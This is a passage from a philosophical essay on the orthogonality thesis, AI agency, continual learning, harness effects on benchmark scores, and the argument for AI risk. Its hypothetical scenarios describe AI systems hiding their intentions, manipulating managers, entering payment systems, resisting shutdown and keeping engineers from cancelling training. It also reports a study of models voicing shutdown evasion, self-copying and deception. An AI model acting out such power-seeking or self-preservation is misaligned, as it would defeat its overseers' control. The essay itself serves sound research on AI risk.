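A model loses what it learns from a prompt when the prompt is gone, unless something saves it, as the file of notes did for Claude Opus 4.8 in its research assignments. Engineers can read such a file and delete a mistaken entry, which is much harder to do with a network's weights. People can therefore supervise learning through notes more easily than training, even when both have the same effect on behaviour.

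### Systems that people train while using them

When Ngo distinguished training from deployment, a reader replied that many systems in use never stop training. He gave the example of KataGo, a leading program for the board game Go, whose developers kept training it after its release. The reader also expected future agents to learn as they work, or to have fixed weights but write things down. Ngo agreed that there would be no sharp line. But he thought that the first generally intelligent systems would probably reach that level before anyone gave them real-world tasks, and that their goals would also be largely settled by then. If he is right, the distinction is still useful, because these systems would develop most of their important capabilities and goals before deployment.

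Some commercial systems are updated much more often than language models usually are. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Behdin and colleagues report that its developers train it on whether programmers accept its suggestions, and that a full cycle of releasing a version, collecting data and updating takes one and a half to two hours. That allows 12 to 16 versions a day. With this method, Cursor Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them.

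Cursor Tab is a trained system with fixed weights during any one request, but over a week it is a learner that has produced around a hundred such systems. Both descriptions are correct, so whether it can pursue a new goal depends on how long it has to adapt. The company chose the reward and runs the retraining cycle, so Cursor Tab isn't a self-retraining agent over either period.

The ride-hailing company Lyft went further in 2021 with an algorithm that matches drivers to passengers and learns from the results as they come in. Each match also affects later choices because it moves a driver to another part of the city. Behdin and colleagues report millions of additional rides and more than $30 million in additional revenue a year. They chose both examples to support their case for continual learning, and in both the company gets quick, reliable feedback. The results are weaker evidence about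 systems whose success is hard to measure, such as a controller that has to negotiate with customs officials.

### No standard model of an agent

People might agree on where learning ends if researchers had a standard account of what an agent is. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that the field has no such account. It does have a standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process, which lists the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. Researchers can name particular learning algorithms, but each algorithm is only one way of building an agent. Abel and colleagues call this focus on environments the first dogma.

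The second dogma is that learning means finding a solution and then stopping. This fits the standard model, because every Markov decision process has a best policy that never needs to change, so a system that has found it can stop learning without losing anything. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want the field to also study learning as continual adaptation, where a system keeps improving and may never reach a final answer.

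Both dogmas make it natural to think of the trained system as the agent. If learning is a search for a policy, it ends when the policy is found, but if learning is adaptation, a frozen policy looks more like a snapshot of an agent. This difference helps explain why the three views disagree, although it doesn't show which is right, since a frozen policy that plans well still meets Bostrom's standard.

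The third dogma, that maximising reward can express every goal, holds only for goals that meet five conditions. One is that the goal ranks every pair of outcomes, which rules out goals that treat some outcomes as impossible to compare. This is a problem in particular for reading the thesis as a claim about the system together with its learning process, because a learner that receives its goals as rewards can't receive every possible goal, even if it learns perfectly.

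*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) concludes that whether something is an agent always depends on an observer's choices about where the system's boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, an observer could say that a policy adapts because its output changes with its input, or that it is fixed because the same input always gets the same response.

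They call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong for this question. An observer can describe the warehouse log as part of the controller or as part of its surroundings, but that choice doesn't change how much computation the log requires or who can edit it.

### Whether agency requires learning

Räz defends a thesis that would favour the learner view or the self-retraining view. He argues that an agent must control its actions, that it controls them only if the mechanism behind them is its own, and that it makes the mechanism its own by learning. The notion of agency he accepts doesn't require consciousness or explicit reasons.

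His main example is a simple game in which an attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and a defender has to move the same way to block it. A learning defender starts with a 50% chance of moving either way after each arrow, and its successful responses become more likely. The attacker moves in the direction of the arrow for 250 rounds, then starts moving in the opposite direction. One version of the learning defender fell from above 90% success to below 10% after this change, and then recovered. A hard-wired defender that always follows the arrow would succeed every time before the change and never afterwards.

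Räz then improves the hard-wired defender so that, if a response fails, it tries the other one the next time the same arrow appears. This defender copes well with the change, and its behaviour depends on its history. Räz still denies that it is an agent, because its designers have specified what it will do in every possible situation. He concludes that an agent has to learn "in the right kind of way", so that the mechanism itself changes through contact with the environment.

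The fixed-rule argument, however, applies to Räz's learning defender as well. Its designers chose its starting probabilities and its update rule, which together determine the probability of each response after every history. Räz admits that the learning rule is the designers' choice. The two defenders seem to differ in how much the designers knew in advance. They gave one a solution that suits this game, and the other a general way of finding solutions. Chollet's measure of intelligence also gives less credit for built-in solutions, but this is a difference of degree, so it can't provide a sharp test of agency.

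Even if Räz is right, his thesis probably doesn't settle what the orthogonality thesis is about. On his account, the sorter that a faulty disk produced by chance isn't an agent, because it never learned anything. But Bostrom's thesis requires only skill at means-ends reasoning, however the system acquired it. Someone who accepts Räz's condition can still defend the existence claim by saying that, for every goal, there could be an agent that learned to pursue it.

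### The model and the software that runs it

In many current systems, engineers work with a division between a trained model and the software around it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) names this division after Descartes' separation of mind and body. The model produces text, including requests to use tools. Ordinary software carries out the requests, selects what to store in memory, sets permissions, and determines when to retry or stop. The model receives information about these steps only if the software includes it in the model's input.

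If the warehouse controller's rule to give up on a jammed gate after three attempts is in the surrounding software, an engineer can change it in a minute. If the controller learned the rule through training, changing it may take another training run. The division between the software and the trained model also shifts. As developers use rewards to train models on long tasks with tools, the models learn to make decisions that the software used to make, such as when to stop.

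The paper also warns that small changes to the software can make the same model look much more or less capable. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results for OpenAI's model with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which shortens long conversations.

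| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort, but the gap is large at every level. At maximum effort, the higher score also cost less, about $17,300 compared with $26,100.

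OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation became too long. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize itself ran the tests on Astra.

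These results support the earlier decision to count the setup that runs a policy as part of the trained system. In the formula ∀*g* ∃π ∃*e* C(π, *e*, *g*), the model is π and the harness is *e*. Astra's score depends on both, so there is no single answer here to how good the model is by itself. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, while the developer's harness gives a better idea of what Astra can do with software built for it.

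The comparison doesn't measure the effect of retraining, because switching harnesses doesn't retrain Astra. It also doesn't show whether more training would have closed the gap under the standard harness, or whether Astra could recognize when it needed training and direct that training. A score near 100% suggests that Astra can learn games like these without retraining. But ARC Prize stresses that the games have a narrow scope and fixed, predictable rules, so Astra may still need retraining for messier tasks such as repairing a gate.

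ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to deal with combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. This comes closer to what the self-retraining reading describes, because Astra built up skills for a subgoal and saved them for reuse. Strictly, this doesn't meet the condition R(*a*, *s*), because writing a program isn't training. But if an agent can get a missing skill by writing a program, a defender of the self-retraining view has little reason to insist on training.

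## Which reading the argument for AI risk needs

For anyone worried about dangerous AI, it matters little whether an agent gets a missing skill by training or by writing a program. It matters much more whether the agent can get the skill at all. The orthogonality thesis owes much of its fame to an argument about this danger, which in short form has three premises:

1. A highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal.
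2. Most such systems would seek resources and resist interference, because both help with most final goals.
3. They would be competent enough to succeed.

The conclusion of the argument for AI risk is that people who build highly intelligent systems risk losing control to them. The second premise is a version of the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that some subgoals, such as staying in operation, help achieve many different final goals.

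Published versions of the argument are longer. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses one by Joe Carlsmith with six premises about the years up to 2070: (1) powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) building agents with acceptable goals will be much harder than building ones that only look acceptable; (4) some agents with unacceptable goals will seek power over people; (5) this will end in the disempowerment of humanity; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. The orthogonality thesis is not one of these premises. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives it a supporting role. He argues that because intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, and instilling the right one is hard, developers can't be extremely confident before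 deployment that they have removed a tendency that most final goals would produce.

### Whether one reading makes every premise true

| Reading | Almost any final goal | Seeks resources, resists interference | Competent enough to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained system | True, if the thesis also requires the system to have the goal | Only if the system plans | Only if its training was broad |
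| Learner | Only if training on a goal instils that goal | Not true of the learner, perhaps true of what it produces | Only if someone runs the right training |
| Self-retraining agent | True, if the goal survives retraining | Plausible for many goals | Only if it can train enough, in time |

The trained-system reading suits the first premise best, but the second premise is about systems that choose means to an end. If the parcel sorter is only a collection of habits, it won't protect its power supply, because nothing in it connects the power supply with parcels.

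The second premise fits the learner poorly. The learner might produce competent systems with a thousand different goals, but it trains only when someone starts it, and it doesn't try to acquire anything for itself. AIXI does act to get as much reward as it can, but that is its only final goal, so it lacks the variety of goals in the first premise.

A self-retraining agent has an extra reason to seek resources. The parcel controller's training runs use computing time, so more computing time could let it acquire more skills. It also has a reason to keep engineers from cancelling those runs. This reading comes closest to making all three premises true of one system, though they can also all be true of a trained system that plans and has broad skills.

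### The missing skills

Suppose the sorter can plan and its final goal is to sort as many parcels as possible, for ever. It satisfies the first premise, but it is skilled only with parcels. To prevent the company from replacing it, it might have to hide its intentions, win over a manager, get into a payment system, buy computing time and keep its own machines running. Say it has a 95% chance of keeping the machines running and a 10% chance at each of the other four steps. If the steps are independent, the plan works about once in 10,000 attempts (0.95 × 0.1⁴ = 0.000095). A system with an 80% chance at every step would succeed about a third of the time.

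In AXRP's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo explains that narrow skill can be so limited because a system can memorise rules of thumb in a narrow domain. Long tasks, varied environments and scarce data all require more than memorised rules.

The gap also weakens the second premise. If an agent expects an attempt to seize power to fail 9,999 times in 10,000, and expects people to switch it off when it fails, it will usually sort more parcels by not trying. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most final goals, but he also proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. He expects the idea to predict behaviour better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Whether an agent would seek power therefore depends partly on whether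 it has the skills to get it.

Broad training would give an AI system its skills. The argument for AI risk also assumes that developers will train systems this broadly and that such systems will have dangerous goals often enough to matter. Developers already train language models broadly enough to handle many tasks without separate training. The second assumption is harder to defend, because the training that provides the skills may also shape the goals, which would contradict process orthogonality.

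Thorstad thinks broad training makes wildly wrong goals less likely. A simple agent may learn to hoard keys, he argues, but a current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. The refusal is weak evidence about what such a system would do, because a system can display the relevant knowledge without acting on it. For example, some of the maths models in the multiple-choice experiment worked out the correct number and then chose option A anyway.

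Self-retraining would also supply the skills, but it adds more assumptions. The agent needs a learner, computing time and something to practise on. It could practise gate repair in a simulator, but a realistic simulator of a suspicious manager is much harder to get. The agent must also keep its final goal through the training and finish before anyone stops it. It may be unable to start if learning how to obtain computing time takes more computing time than it has. Engineers can make that more likely by limiting its budget and requiring approval for each run, so the third premise depends partly on what people allow.

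Neither repair requires the full orthogonality thesis. Even if broad training can produce only a few kinds of final goal, there is still a risk if some of them are dangerous and developers can't reliably avoid the dangerous ones.

### Müller and Cannon's two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a different fault in the argument. They reduce it to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both, but think the first is true only if "intelligence" means general intelligence, and the second only if it means instrumental intelligence. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

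They then try each meaning of intelligence in both premises. If it means general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, and a system with far greater general intelligence should be able to do so too. The premise about control becomes doubtful if both premises use instrumental intelligence. Programs that play Go better than any human already exist, and they aren't a threat to humanity, because their calculations cover only the board.

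To become a threat, such a program would have to think beyond the game, which Müller and Cannon regard as part of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. Their imagined Go system realises that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but never realises that some things matter more than winning at Go, a limit they call arbitrary.

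They also consider two assumptions that could rescue the argument. The first is that no goal is better than another, so there is nothing to find out by reflecting. The second is that a system could see what is right and still have no motivation to do it. They think both need a substantial defence, and that the second would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary.

Häggström replies that all intelligence is instrumental, since he can't think of any part of it that wouldn't serve some goal. He accepts that a superintelligent system might sometimes reflect on its final goal. But it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has, as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill. It would therefore keep that goal except in special cases such as threats and bargains.

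He also distinguishes two ways a thought could be out of a system's reach. The system might be unable to consider it, or might consider it and not conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player can consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility. But if it takes "negative utility" to mean fewer wins, and killing everyone wouldn't change the number of wins, it will conclude that the claim is false. Similarly, greater intelligence makes people less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

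Häggström admits that most of this reasoning fails if three disputed claims are all true: there is an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and any agent that knows it must act on it. He also sees some circularity in his own position. When someone suggested that a paperclip maximiser might discover a worthier goal, he replied that such a machine would never have been a true paperclip maximiser. That reply assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is defending. He is sceptical of the three claims but thinks uncertainty about them should lower the estimated risk without removing it.

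His reply gives a good reason why the limit need not be arbitrary. The parcel controller considers gates, vans and managers because they affect how many parcels get through. By that standard, it is useful for the Go player to consider a bribe, but usually not to consider whether Go matters. Müller and Cannon also ask how a system that knows only a game would begin to consider anything else. Häggström doesn't explain this, and starts instead with a superintelligent system that already has the skills to do so.

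The fault that Müller and Cannon describe concerns which kind of ability "intelligence" refers to, whereas the ambiguity about the agent concerns which thing has that ability. Even if Häggström is right that all intelligence is instrumental, a system trained only on parcels still can't persuade a manager. Even if everyone agreed that the agent is the self-retraining controller, Müller and Cannon could still ask why it never questions its goal of handling parcels. The two faults overlap when a system has to step outside its original task, since it may need new skills to do so.

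### From possible goals to likely ones

Critics also say that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible and then use it as a claim about what is likely. Defenders answer that the thesis only had to refute the view that intelligence necessarily brings good goals, and one possible counterexample is enough for that. According to one commenter on Ngo's post about training and deployment, many thoughtful people once believed that a smarter AI would necessarily be good, because it would work out what was right. Many also believed that an AI wouldn't deceive people or take their resources unless it hated them or someone had programmed it to. The orthogonality thesis was a response to the first belief, and instrumental convergence was a response to the second. Another commenter added that Yudkowsky had at first dismissed alignment research because he thought moral truths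 would motivate any mind that understood them.

Ngo accepted this history but thought people had drawn too much from it, because refuting a bad argument for safety doesn't show that disaster is the default outcome. He borrowed Ben Garfinkel's example of a car. Almost all possible ways of putting one together leave out the steering wheel, but we can infer very little from this about the cars people build. The first commenter replied that counting possibilities is reasonable when one knows almost nothing else. If most faces of a strange die mean disaster, a player should worry about the next throw, even if someone has loaded the die in an unknown way.

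A small calculation shows how much depends on the loading. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 possible goals are dangerous. If developers picked a goal at random, the chance of a dangerous one would be 99%. If their training methods produce one of the ten harmless goals 95% of the time, the chance is 5%, although exactly the same goals are possible. That is still a serious risk. With 20 systems whose failures are independent, the chance that at least one has a dangerous goal is 64%. (Systems from similar training would probably fail together, which would make the chance lower.)

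Ngo and the commenter also disagreed about how many goals are dangerous. The commenter argued that even a modest-sounding goal, such as putting a strawberry on a plate, had turned out to be dangerous once people tried to specify it for a superintelligence. Ngo answered that he could put a strawberry on a plate without causing a catastrophe, because people can have goals that are limited in scope. Nobody knows how to write either a limited goal or a simple unlimited one into an AI, so he saw no reason to treat unlimited goals as the default. The commenter suggested that Ngo might behave differently if he woke up in a giant robot among foolish aliens who ordered him to move a berry. They did not settle the question, and neither had much evidence about the goals that training produces.

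Mathematical results about power-seeking also rely on counting. Thorstad examines a theorem by Alex Turner and colleagues about agents that maximise reward. In a simplified case, an agent can shut down for good or enter one of three other permanent states. Across all the ways of assigning the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states, shutting down is best in only a quarter. In this sense, staying on is best for "most" assignments of rewards.

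Thorstad objects by imagining that the shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large region where an agent can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and three remain outside it, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland in three quarters of the possible preference orders. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose Dreamland, and developers could avoid the danger by offering it to them. If a sensible agent would instead treat all nine states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

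The argument also gives too little support for the step from what would help an agent to what it would do. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent might similarly find power useful and still refuse to disempower humanity to get it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise argues that, without strong further premises, the usefulness of self-preservation doesn't establish that shutting down an AI would be catastrophically difficult. An agent that cared only about parcels would have no other values to restrain it, but whether training tends to produce such single-minded agents is an empirical question.

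### Ngo's training convergence thesis

Ngo therefore restates instrumental convergence as a claim about what training produces. His training convergence thesis is that a wide range of the environments in which people could train a generally intelligent AI would lead it to pursue certain convergent goals, such as self-preservation. Even if the trained system is the agent, the learner and its environment matter because they determine which of the possible agents people get.

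A system could come to seek resources in two ways. It might learn some other final goal and work out that resources would help achieve it. Or training might make it value resources for their own sake, because systems that did so earned more reward, much as the maze agents came to value keys. It would then not need to reason that resources are useful. Ngo predicts that sufficiently rich environments and difficult objectives will produce final goals of self-preservation, gaining power, and acquiring resources and knowledge.

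Ngo limits the prediction in several ways. A system that can't improve itself during training won't learn to value self-improvement, though it may later recognize that self-improvement is useful. Training changes a system in small steps, so it is unlikely to instil a habit of tampering with rewards if the system almost never happens to find a way to do it. He also excludes training in which other AI systems give feedback that people couldn't give.

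*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* points out that the result also depends on the internal representations a policy learns. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* treats convergent goals, such as power and knowledge, as one of several possible results, and says the outcome could be a mixture of them.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested how one kind of training affects such behaviour. They gave the same 76 tasks to 16 versions of a language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive stages of its training. The tasks gave the model opportunities to express reasoning associated with evading shutdown, copying itself or deceiving people, and another model judged the answers. Such reasoning appeared in 25% of responses after training on example answers, and in 38% after training on preferences between answers. The last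 stage rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. The figure reached 46% early in that stage, at step 200, but fell to 12% by the end.

Between the first version and the last, the model stopped producing such reasoning on 13 tasks and started on three. The exact rates are uncertain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of the answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. The written answers also don't show whether the model had any corresponding goal. Still, the result counts against the claim that more training by reward always makes a model express more power-seeking. It is a weaker test of Ngo's thesis, which concerns environments rich enough to produce general intelligence. He expects such environments to require action over long periods, so that gaining influence early can help later, whereas a model seldom needs influence over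 anyone to solve a maths problem.
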